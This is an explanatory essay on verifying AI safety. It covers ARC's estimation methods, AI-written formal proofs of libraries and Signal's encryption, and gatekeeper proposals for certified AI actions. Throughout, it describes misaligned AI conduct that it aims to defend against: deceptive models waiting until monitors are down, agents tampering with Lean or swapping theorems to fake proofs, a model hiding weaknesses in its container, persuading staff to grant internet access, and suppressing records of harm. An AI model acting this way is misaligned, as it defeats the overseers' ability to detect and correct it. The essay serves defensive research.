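The first experiments went badly. ARC's summary, *Low probability estimation in language models*, describes an attempt to estimate how often transformers produce a particular rare token. One method fitted a probability distribution to values inside the model and extrapolated to the rare case. The other searched for inputs that produce the token. Both beat random sampling, but the search did better. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, says in *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* that this was a negative but not conclusive result for ARC's ideas.

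ARC then turned to a simpler problem, untrained networks with random weights. The aim is to calculate a network's average output over random inputs without running it. This is easy for a single unit. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then 3x₁ + 4x₂ also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and its standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU over such a curve is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the unit's average output is about 2.

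In later layers the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and they depend on each other. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this by passing a summary of the values from layer to layer. The summary contains the averages, measures of how strongly pairs of values vary together, and similar measures for larger groups, which capture the departures from a bell curve. Tracking larger groups takes more computation but gives a better estimate in wide enough networks.

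On networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method beat random sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. ARC hasn't optimised the program, and in practice it often takes longer to run than sampling.

The results for rare events are more striking. Wu and colleagues changed the networks to output 1 if a certain value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the value exceeds 3. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random trials would need. In that many trials, an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000 has about a 1% chance of occurring at least once. Their method estimated probabilities of that size with a typical error of less than 30%, and it beat all the alternatives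 they tried for probabilities down to roughly 1 in 57 million.

But a random network has learned nothing, so it has no hidden goal to find. Training creates patterns that the method would miss, because it assumes only the simplest departures from a bell curve matter. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, but this worked slightly less well than ordinary training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares estimating random networks to the first half of a proof by induction. The second half would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training, using a growing record of the patterns that training puts into the weights. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, writes that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's public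 contest to improve its estimates is also limited to random networks.

### Could an estimate do the job of a proof?

For an AI that isn't trying to hide anything, an estimate could well be more useful than a proof. A developer choosing between two models would learn more from estimates of their failure rates that are accurate to within 30% than from a proof that each fails less than a third of the time. Estimates could also guide training, as ordinary measures of error already do, even though they aren't guarantees.

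The presumption of independence is least reliable in the case that matters most for loss of control, where an AI wants to cause harm without getting caught. Such an AI would wait until both monitors were down. This would create the pattern that raises the risk from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹², and until someone found that pattern, the estimate would be a million times too low. A proof can't underestimate the risk in this way, provided its assumptions hold.

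To guard against this danger, ARC strictly forbids its methods from assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on all of a hundred test inputs. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is close to 1. Under ARC's rule, the estimate is 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is practically 0, until an explanation shows why the other inputs should also give 1. Good behaviour in tests is therefore not enough to give a model a good estimate. A flawed model could still get one if the search for patterns missed something, and training a model to improve its estimate would tend to favour models with the flaws that the search misses.

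Anyone can check a proof, so it can also convince someone who distrusts its author. ARC doesn't require its explanations to do this. For instance, a training process might have picked a network because it was, by chance, unusually dangerous, and the explanation could then only include this as a claim, with no evidence for it in the weights. Most cryptographers also believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would. ARC proposes to handle both problems by watching the network throughout training. That may work for a developer, but not for someone who receives a finished network from a source they don't trust.

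Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, said in the discussion of Matolcsi's essay *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that very small estimates may also get "lost in the noise". A calculation with errors of around one in a million can't distinguish a risk of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻⁸. Matolcsi's main worry is about which facts need explaining. Some facts, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", just come from the data and need no further explanation. If "this model behaves nicely when asked to" could be treated as the same kind of fact, a deceptive model would go undetected.

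Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, replied that the plan has changed. ARC now intends to explain everything the network computes and to use data only for facts about the outside world. Christiano added that "the model behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that selects for simple facts wouldn't start from it. The answer is reasonable, but nobody can test it until ARC has a method that works on trained networks.

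In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

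## What can AI-written proofs secure in the software around a model?

ARC's difficulties come from trying to explain something that nobody designed, whereas people designed the software around a model, including the operating systems, the encryption and the code that reads files. Engineers have proved properties of such software for decades, but until recently the proofs took so much expert work that hardly anyone wrote them. In the autumn of 2026, two teams had AI agents write millions of lines of proof about widely used code within weeks.

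### What a proof used to cost

The best-known example of how much work verification used to take is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and one of its jobs is to decide which program may use which part of memory. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. The ratio of proof to code varies between projects. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), compared with 23 times for seL4.

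DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such a kernel in a programme called HACMS. Boeing put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and professional hackers started with full control of one part of its mission computer, which ran ordinary Linux. They could crash the software they controlled, but they couldn't break out of it or interfere with the flight. Nobody had verified the Linux part, and it presumably had the usual bugs, but the kernel isolated it from the helicopter's critical systems. A company could confine an AI model in the same way.

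AI has quickly changed how much work verification takes. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert was surprised that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps, but still had to guide it like a project manager. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification mainstream. By the following summer, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reported on a collection of security software that AI agents had both written and verified. The verification required an automatic prover to establish 49,280 separate facts. In November, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) described how a team of coding agents moved the CompCert compiler and its proofs to the proof assistant Lean in six weeks.

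### No crashes in 123 libraries

A library is code that other programs reuse, for example to open images or unpack compressed files. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether they break. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes some bytes and passes them to the library.

Suppose a library crashes only when four specific bytes of a file hold one particular value. Purely random testing would hit that value about once in 4.3 billion tries. Real fuzzing tools search more efficiently, but they still try only some of the inputs.

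Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem turned such tests into theorems. Their AI model, Claude, wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the claim, which has this form:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion

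A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Attackers can often use such an error to take over the program. An assertion is a check that programmers put in the code, for example to confirm that a length is never negative.

The proofs cover compiled programs, meaning the instructions a processor carries out rather than the source code, so they also rule out errors that a compiler might introduce. But the processor in the proofs is a mathematical model of RISC-V, a relatively simple family of chips. The model also includes the behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory, and each program runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time.

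The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the entire seL4 proof. The small core of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it patched bugs that prevented a proof. In those cases the theorem applies to the patched library, so users benefit only if they install the patch. Some entry points remained unproved, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications for anyone who wants to try proving them.

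The theorem covers only what each entry point does with the library, so there may still be bugs that appear when a program calls the library in other ways. It also doesn't establish that the results are right. An image library that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy the theorem, as would one that ignored its input and exited.

The choice of machine is another limitation. Anthropic notes that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", with a different version of the standard C library, glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder it is to verify programs in that setting. Even a simple program calls a routine that compares two pieces of text. This routine has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version, while the version glibc uses on Leip's x86 processor has 316, with 45 jumps between them.

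Leip's team still proved a security property of a complete x86 program about six weeks after starting. They believe this is the first published proof of its kind. The proof assumes a specific processor and no outside interference with the program, and it allows the program to crash during startup, before its own code runs. The proof covers one small program, but the description of the processor can be reused for later ones.

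### Signal's encryption

Secrecy takes much more work to specify than crashing, which is easy to define for any program. Google DeepMind attempted to specify it for the messaging app Signal. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), agents proved security properties of libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption. They worked from its compiled code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use.

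Three of the properties are as follows:

- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a phone's keys today can't read messages from before the theft.
- Post-compromise security means that messages become secret again some time after a theft, once the phones have exchanged fresh keys.
- Authentication means that a message really comes from the person it seems to come from.

A fourth is the secrecy of the handshake, the first exchange in which two phones agree on keys.

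The team used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key, and shows that an attacker couldn't get the key by intercepting, replaying or altering messages. A computational proof treats the attacker as a program with limited computing power and shows that it would almost never succeed, provided the underlying mathematical problems are hard. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof covers future attackers with quantum computers, but only for the handshake.

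The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean in four weeks. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the security properties and what each processor instruction does. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes the result as a verification of Signal's core protections "down to machine instructions".

| Project | What it covers | Lines of proof | Time |
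|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | 180 million | A few weeks |
| AlphaProof Code | One-to-one messaging in libsignal | 6.5 million | 4 weeks |

The times aren't directly comparable, because a calendar week may include the work of many agents and several experts. Length also doesn't make a proof better, since AI agents have little reason to be brief and proofs about machine code need more steps than proofs about C. But it's hard to imagine anyone paying people to write 180 million lines of proof.

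The Signal proof also covers only a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, side channels and key generation as outside the proof. If an app chose predictable keys, for instance, an attacker could read every message even though the theorem was true.

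DeepMind found no new flaws in the parts it examined. To check that the specification was strong enough to catch flaws, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program. The agents then proved that each version violated one of the security properties.

### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Schneier (2026) welcomed the result in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, but a commenter on the post asked who was going to read six million lines. The commenter estimated that a paperback has about 10,000 lines, so the proof would fill 650 paperbacks.

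Nobody needs to read AI-written proofs, because Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Kleppmann argues that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if the models make things up. The same reasoning applies to a model that is trying to deceive its developers. People do need to read the 26,000 trusted lines, which would fill fewer than three paperbacks.

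But a dishonest agent could attack the checking process instead of writing a proof. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of whether language models can prove conjectures, considers agents that control the computer they work on. Such an agent could alter its copy of Lean or replace the statement it is supposed to prove with an easier one. It could also submit a file that runs other code while Lean compiles it, or one that adds a "theorem" without passing it through Lean's kernel.

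The study's defences are fairly simple:

1. Take only the text of the proof from the agent's computer, and compile it on a separate one with a clean copy of Lean.
2. Send every step through a fresh copy of the kernel.
3. Confirm that the final theorem is the one people asked for, and that it relies on no axioms except Lean's three standard ones.

People then have to trust only the kernel, the container that isolates the submitted code, and the program that makes these comparisons. But the container is itself the kind of security software that proofs like these are meant to secure.

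The kernel can't tell whether a theorem is the right one to prove. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example in which an AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. In simplified form:

for all data smaller than 1 GB and every compression level, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This property is valuable and easy to understand, but a program that leaves the data unchanged also satisfies it. If users care about saving space, the specification needs another line requiring that, and only someone who knows what the library is for would notice the omission.

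The AI also wrote its own Lean version of zlib, and the theorem applies to that version, not to the C library that runs on most computers.

### The case against, and how far it goes

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) responds to an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise one of the company's own programs and received 16 sets of bug fixes. Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus, who work for the software verification firm Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real and consider AI with formal methods an excellent way to find more. But they argue that such a run doesn't show that the program is correct if an AI wrote the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviewed the model or the specification.

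One of their objections is that the AI may not describe the program accurately. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how etcd, a widely used database, uses a published method called Raft to keep several computers in agreement. Claude returned more or less the description from the Raft paper's appendix, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real program.

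Their other objection is that the theorem may not express what anyone intended. In one test, researchers gave an AI the false statement "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" to translate into Lean. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The AI specified that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from a condition that can never hold, so Lean would accept a proof of the false statement.

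Rewarding an AI for finished proofs gives it an incentive to write theorems like this, and they aren't rare. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Using a second AI to review specifications helps somewhat, though in one benchmark the AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

The Anthropic and DeepMind projects avoid the first objection fairly well. They start from the compiled program, so no AI has to interpret the source code. People must still trust the description of the processor, but Leip points out that they only need to establish that trust once, since the same description works for every program. Engineers can also test the description by running the same instructions on a real chip.

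The projects differ on the second objection. Anthropic took its specifications from existing tests, and "doesn't crash" is hard to misunderstand. DeepMind needed new specifications, so human experts reviewed every one, and the system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved text. The old bugs provided a further check.

That still leaves a lot to read carefully. There are about three times as many trusted lines for Signal as there are lines in all of seL4's C code, and an error in them could make the theorem mean less than people think. The agents also audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of it for a person to recheck. This saved a lot of time, but it would be a poor safeguard if people distrusted the agents.

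Most of the money spent on seL4 went on the proof, but people now spend their time deciding what a program should do. For a concurrent queue, an example from Tolmach and Klaus, they have to decide whether memory can run out and which operations can be interrupted. AI can help with these choices, but the proof checker can't verify them. They are still much easier for a queue than for the behaviour of a model, where words like "honest" have no agreed definition.

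### What this could protect at an AI company

An AI company has two main reasons to want secure software. It has to keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, and it may have to keep the model from getting out. Both depend on some of the same code, so a bug that lets a thief copy the weights might also let a model copy itself.

Much of this code resembles what the 2026 projects verified:

| Part of the system | What a proof could establish | Closest example |
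|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The program running the model can't reach other programs' memory | seL4 |
| Encryption | Someone who intercepts the weights in transit can't read them | AlphaProof Code |
| Code that opens users' files | No uploaded file can take over the server | Anthropic and Theorem |
| Checker for an agent's actions | The agent never performs an action on the forbidden list | The email rule described earlier |

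The proof of the email rule assumed that every email went through the checker. A verified kernel could guarantee this by giving the agent's program no other way to reach the network.

A similar rule could slow the theft of a model. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, and a small program counts the data leaving the building and cuts it off at 1 gigabyte a day. Copying the whole model out would then take about 1,000 days. The program is simple enough to verify, and the limit would apply no matter who was sending the data, why, or how they disguised it.

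Proofs are particularly suited to this software because the attacker may be better at finding bugs than the defenders. Anthropic writes that AI can already find and exploit bugs easily. If a company searches its own code and fixes the bugs it finds, a more capable model may still find others. A proof that no file can crash a program covers every possible file, including those that only a future model would think of.

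Verification also makes it less risky to let AI write the software. A model that wanted to escape could hide a weakness in the code for its own container, and human reviewers might well miss it. But if the weakness violated the specification, the proof would fail. The model might still find a weakness that the specification doesn't cover, such as one that leaks information through how long a calculation takes.

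*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes small, widely used programs (fewer than 200,000 lines) as the safer investment, and recommends clear plans for getting people to use the verified versions. Kernels, encryption and file readers fit this description. Microsoft has started verifying one such library, SymCrypt. Its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that cryptographic code is so heavily optimised that it rarely looks like the clean method in the official standard, and that testing alone isn't enough.

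The software that trains and runs a large model is much harder to verify. It runs many operations at once across thousands of graphics cards, while the proofs by Anthropic and Leip cover only programs that do one thing at a time. Concurrent programs have far more cases to check because their threads can interleave their steps in many ways. Two threads with ten steps each can run in 184,756 different orders. Someone would also have to write a precise description of the graphics cards, as Leip did for one x86 processor.

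Verifying only some of the software protects the weights less than it might seem to, because a thief needs only one way in. If a company verified nine of the ten programs that handle its weights, the thief would attack the tenth. A better plan, as with the helicopter, is to verify the small part that keeps the others apart and assume that everything else will fail. Even then, the company has to trust its hardware and its staff. An employee with the right password can copy the weights from a server that fully meets its verified specification.

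### What the model wants and what it advises

None of these theorems covers what the model has learned. A verified kernel treats a model's weights as a block of numbers and confines them to their assigned memory, whether the model is helpful or is waiting for a chance to cause harm. Software can also prove that the weights on a server are the ones the developer tested, but any hidden goal that training produced would be in those weights too.

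A contained model still has to communicate with someone to be useful, and the messages it sends through the permitted channel can do harm without breaking any rule about memory or networks. It could give an engineer a subtly wrong design, or persuade a manager that a rival's model is about to overtake theirs. Signal has the same limitation, since its encryption protects a fraudster's messages as well as anyone else's.

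The kernel enforces whatever permissions the staff set for the model's container, even if they set them on the model's advice. Suppose the company asks its model how to speed up a slow project, and the model gives good arguments for granting it direct access to the internet. If the staff agree and change the permissions, the kernel will allow that access.

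## Could an AI acting in the open world be given a proof of safety?

Verified software can keep a model off the internet, but it can't prevent the harm caused when people follow the model's advice. A safety proof covering that harm would have to account for what happens in the world after the model speaks or acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes such proofs for AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous. Its 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, and Joseph Halpern, who worked on the causal definition of harm.

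The proposal has three parts. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the action meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the chance that it doesn't. Most proofs about neural networks so far have linked a network's inputs to its outputs, whereas these would link its actions to outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier checks only its actions.

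Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would give if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: handwritten formulas for a few simple properties | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
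| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a calculation that would cover every case if it ran forever | 9: a proved limit on the chance of failure |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above for dangerous systems, but a high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. A level 9 proof that relies on a level 1 world model is valid only for a simulator that nobody understands. At level 5 for world models, no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. That may be achievable for a specification like "this program never divides by zero", but it is very unlikely to be achievable for "nobody gets hurt".

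Engineers can use different levels of detail in the same model. They might model a robot's motors in detail but describe the people around it only by limits on what they could do. For example, the model could allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to three metres per second, and the proof would have to cover every path within that limit.

### One action at the gate

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme, proposes that an AI act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", which blocks any action that comes without a certificate. The plan suggests balancing an electricity grid as a possible use.

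Suppose a small grid has four power stations. Each can supply up to 50 megawatts and can reach full power at once. Every hour, an AI decides which of them to run. One decision might go like this:

1. Before the AI starts, engineers agree on a world model. It says that demand in the next hour will be between 80 and 100 megawatts. It also says that each running station has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and that failures are independent.
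2. They also agree on a specification, which is that the chance of a blackout in that hour must be at most one in a million.
3. The AI proposes switching one station off to save fuel. Two stations can meet the highest demand, so a blackout would require two of the remaining three to fail. There are three such pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so the risk could be about three in a million. The AI can't produce a certificate, and the gatekeeper refuses.
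4. The AI proposes running all four stations at half power instead. A blackout would now require three failures. There are four ways to choose three stations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, so the total is at most four in a billion. The AI submits this argument as its certificate.
5. A small checking program confirms the argument, and the gatekeeper lets the action through.
6. During the hour, a monitor compares the real grid with the model. If demand reaches 104 megawatts, the model is wrong, so the AI loses control and a simple backup system takes over. The backup might cut off factories that have agreed to this in advance.
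7. When the hour is up, the AI needs a new certificate. Without one, the backup takes over.

Real certificates would be far longer, and in Dalrymple's plan AI would help experts write the model and the specification, search for proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify. A separate, formally verified program would check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them.

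People do have to trust the world model. If a cold night froze the fuel supply to all four stations, they would fail together. The town would lose power even though every step of the proof was correct.

### The arithmetic of a guarantee

Suppose a certificate limits the chance of harm to one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. If the model is wrong, the proof gives no protection, so the only safe assumption is that harm will follow. The total is then

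P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001

or about 1%. Nearly all of this comes from the model. A better proof that lowered the limit to one in a trillion would still leave the total at about 1%, while a better model with only a 0.1% chance of being wrong would cut it to about a tenth of that.

Many mistakes in a model do no harm, but assuming the worst is more reasonable when an AI is searching for the best plan that will pass. If the AI considers 1,000 plans and the model overrates ten of them, the AI is more likely to choose one of those ten. Nobody can prove the 1% figure, because it is a judgement about how well the model fits the world.

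Small risks also add up over many actions. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a model that has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that an AI is safe for n steps according to the model, the chance that it really is safe is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million, this gives:

| Steps | Chance of safety is at least |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% |
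| 1,000,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% |

An AI that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. The figures are lower limits on safety, so the AI may be much safer, but the guarantee no longer proves it. The same arithmetic applies to a limit on the probability of harm per action. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a billion actions would require a limit of about one in a hundred billion for each action.

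A mistake in the world model may also persist. If the engineers were wrong to treat the power stations as independent, they were wrong in every hour. A 1% chance of such a mistake therefore stays at 1% however long the AI runs. But if 500 companies used the same world model, there would be a 1% chance that all their guarantees were worthless at once.

### Listening to the most worried theory

One way to deal with an uncertain world model is to use many models at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which each member has a different theory of the world that fits the evidence so far. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the member with the right theory is outvoted. If the committee instead acts on its members' highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the danger.

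Some theories are more plausible than others, and a committee that listened to every wild theory would never do anything. Bayesian statistics starts by giving each theory a probability, called its prior, and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose an AI proposes an action, the limit on harm is 1%, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
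| A | 90% | 0.001% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is about 0.8%, so a gatekeeper that used the average would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues instead keep every theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the likelier ones, and use the highest prediction among those theories. If α is 0.05, B stays and C drops out, so the estimate is 2% and the gatekeeper refuses. If α is 0.004, C stays too and the estimate is 60%.

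They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never drops out and the estimate of harm is never too low. For example, if the true theory had a prior of 10%, an α below 0.005 would give 95% confidence. But nobody knows the true theory's prior, because nobody knows which theory is true. If the true theory isn't on the list, its prior is zero and the guarantee doesn't hold.

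The rule was not clearly useful in their experiment. In a simple game, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns. Higher payoffs were better, but any payoff above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to 0, the gatekeeper rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. In between, the rule did about as well as using the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game had 1,024 possible theories with equal priors, so 95% confidence would require an α below 0.00005, which would let the agent do almost nothing.

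Even a gatekeeper that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

One of their ideas applies directly to loss of control. An AI might learn to stop people from recording harm instead of avoiding harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories "this causes harm" and "this causes recorded harm" make the same predictions, so evidence can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, both theories would probably stay on the list. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the gatekeeper can block the first attempt to tamper.

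Many practical problems remain. Calculating the probabilities exactly would take far too much computation, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with a neural network. The AI that proposes actions might then find inputs that fool this network, as attackers already do with image classifiers.

### Is proof the only way?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also helped write the 2024 proposal, had already made the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They write that an AI, however clever, "can't do what is provably impossible".

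They want AI to discover useful methods and then write them as proof-carrying code, which is ordinary software with a proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips would run only this kind of code. They don't expect the finished software to contain neural networks, whose great advantage is their ability to learn. Once a network has found a good method, they argue, ordinary code should be able to carry it out just as efficiently.

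Secure chips would also check proofs before a drone took off or a laboratory machine made DNA. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the data centre, the DNA machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack would have to get past all four checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that nothing less than a proof is enough. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. Computers have a finite number of possible states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. They expect a powerful enough AI to find that way and a malicious one to use it.

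But people usually know only that nobody has found a proof of a property, not that none exists. The property may be true even if its shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down, and then there is no violation to find. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system can be safe without an explicit proof. They reply that people would then have to rely on other evidence, which a hostile AI could fake. That is a good reason to prefer a proof where one is available, but it doesn't show that a proof can be found.

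The theorem also doesn't establish whether the axioms describe the real machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs about the hardware too, along with sensors that erase secret keys if someone tampers with a chip. Each hardware proof needs a model of what an attacker can physically do.

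*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely reliable in ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This seems right for a power station, but the models most likely to be wrong are those of biology and people, which nobody derives from fundamental physics.

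Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon transform theorem proving, and the millions of lines of proof that AI agents wrote in 2026 support this prediction. Their plan also requires turning what a neural network has learned into readable code. ARC has struggled to explain even tiny networks, which suggests that this step is much further off. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that it may take an AGI to do it, and that by then it may be too late.

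### Objections that have an answer

Andrew Dickson's essay on the limits of formal verification criticises both papers, mainly on the grounds that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance lander, for example, but nobody proved that it would land safely on Mars. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

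Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Ammann answers that a model can leave out much and still be true. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. The proof about the machine on a track likewise needed a limit on the strength of the gusts, not a weather forecast.

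The same answer applies to much of the objection about missing data, because a proof that some quantity stays below a limit can start from a range of possible conditions. Dickson argues that a precise simulation needs precise starting conditions, which nobody can measure for something like a human body. Scientists who mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and one of them thought a map of the whole brain was unlikely for decades.

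Their most useful disagreement is about viruses. Dickson says that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann proposes an easier test, checking whether any protein in the virus could help it get into a human cell. That requires a model of a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no protein can do it, the virus can't infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but such mistakes are acceptable in a safety check. She concedes that nobody can yet use it for a full defence against new diseases.

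Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero, when engineers can only estimate how often a bridge or a drone will fail. Ammann replies that guarantees come in several strengths:

- A proof can show that something never happens, such as two motors running at once.
- It can show that the chance of something is at most 1%.
- It can show that an estimate will approach the right answer as the computer runs for longer.

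The last kind is weak because we may not know how close the estimate is when someone stops the computation. But all three are more than guesses. Theory can also help without giving certainty, as it has with bridges. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Dickson's objection is stronger against Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of an AI that provably never lies or escapes.

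Finally, Dickson expects any guarantee to cover only short periods. Ammann says this can be enough if a simple backup system is always ready. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still restore safety after the AI's next two steps or so. If it can't prove this, the backup takes over immediately. Repeating the check can protect a system for as long as it runs, but only if the AI's actions can be undone or contained, which isn't true of a persuasive message that someone has already read.

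### Objections that survive

A cautious model can be true but useless. Suppose an AI is about to send an engineer a message, and the world model has to specify how the engineer might react. If the model allows for any reaction, including sabotage, no message will ever pass the safety check. If it rules some reactions out, someone has to justify that, and there is no accepted theory of what a very persuasive AI could talk a person into. In the comments on Ammann's essay, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that cautious models can be both sound and informative enough to matter. That seems fair for models of people, but it is too sweeping as a general claim, since researchers have such models for drones and steered vehicles.

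Ammann's example of a good simplification comes from a Google DeepMind robot that plays table tennis. Its developers had trouble simulating the soft rubber of the bat, so they represented it with three extra springs, and the robot still learned to beat some human players. She notes that no one has proved a limit on the springs' error. The robot shows that a rough model can be good enough for table tennis, but a safety proof requires a much higher standard.

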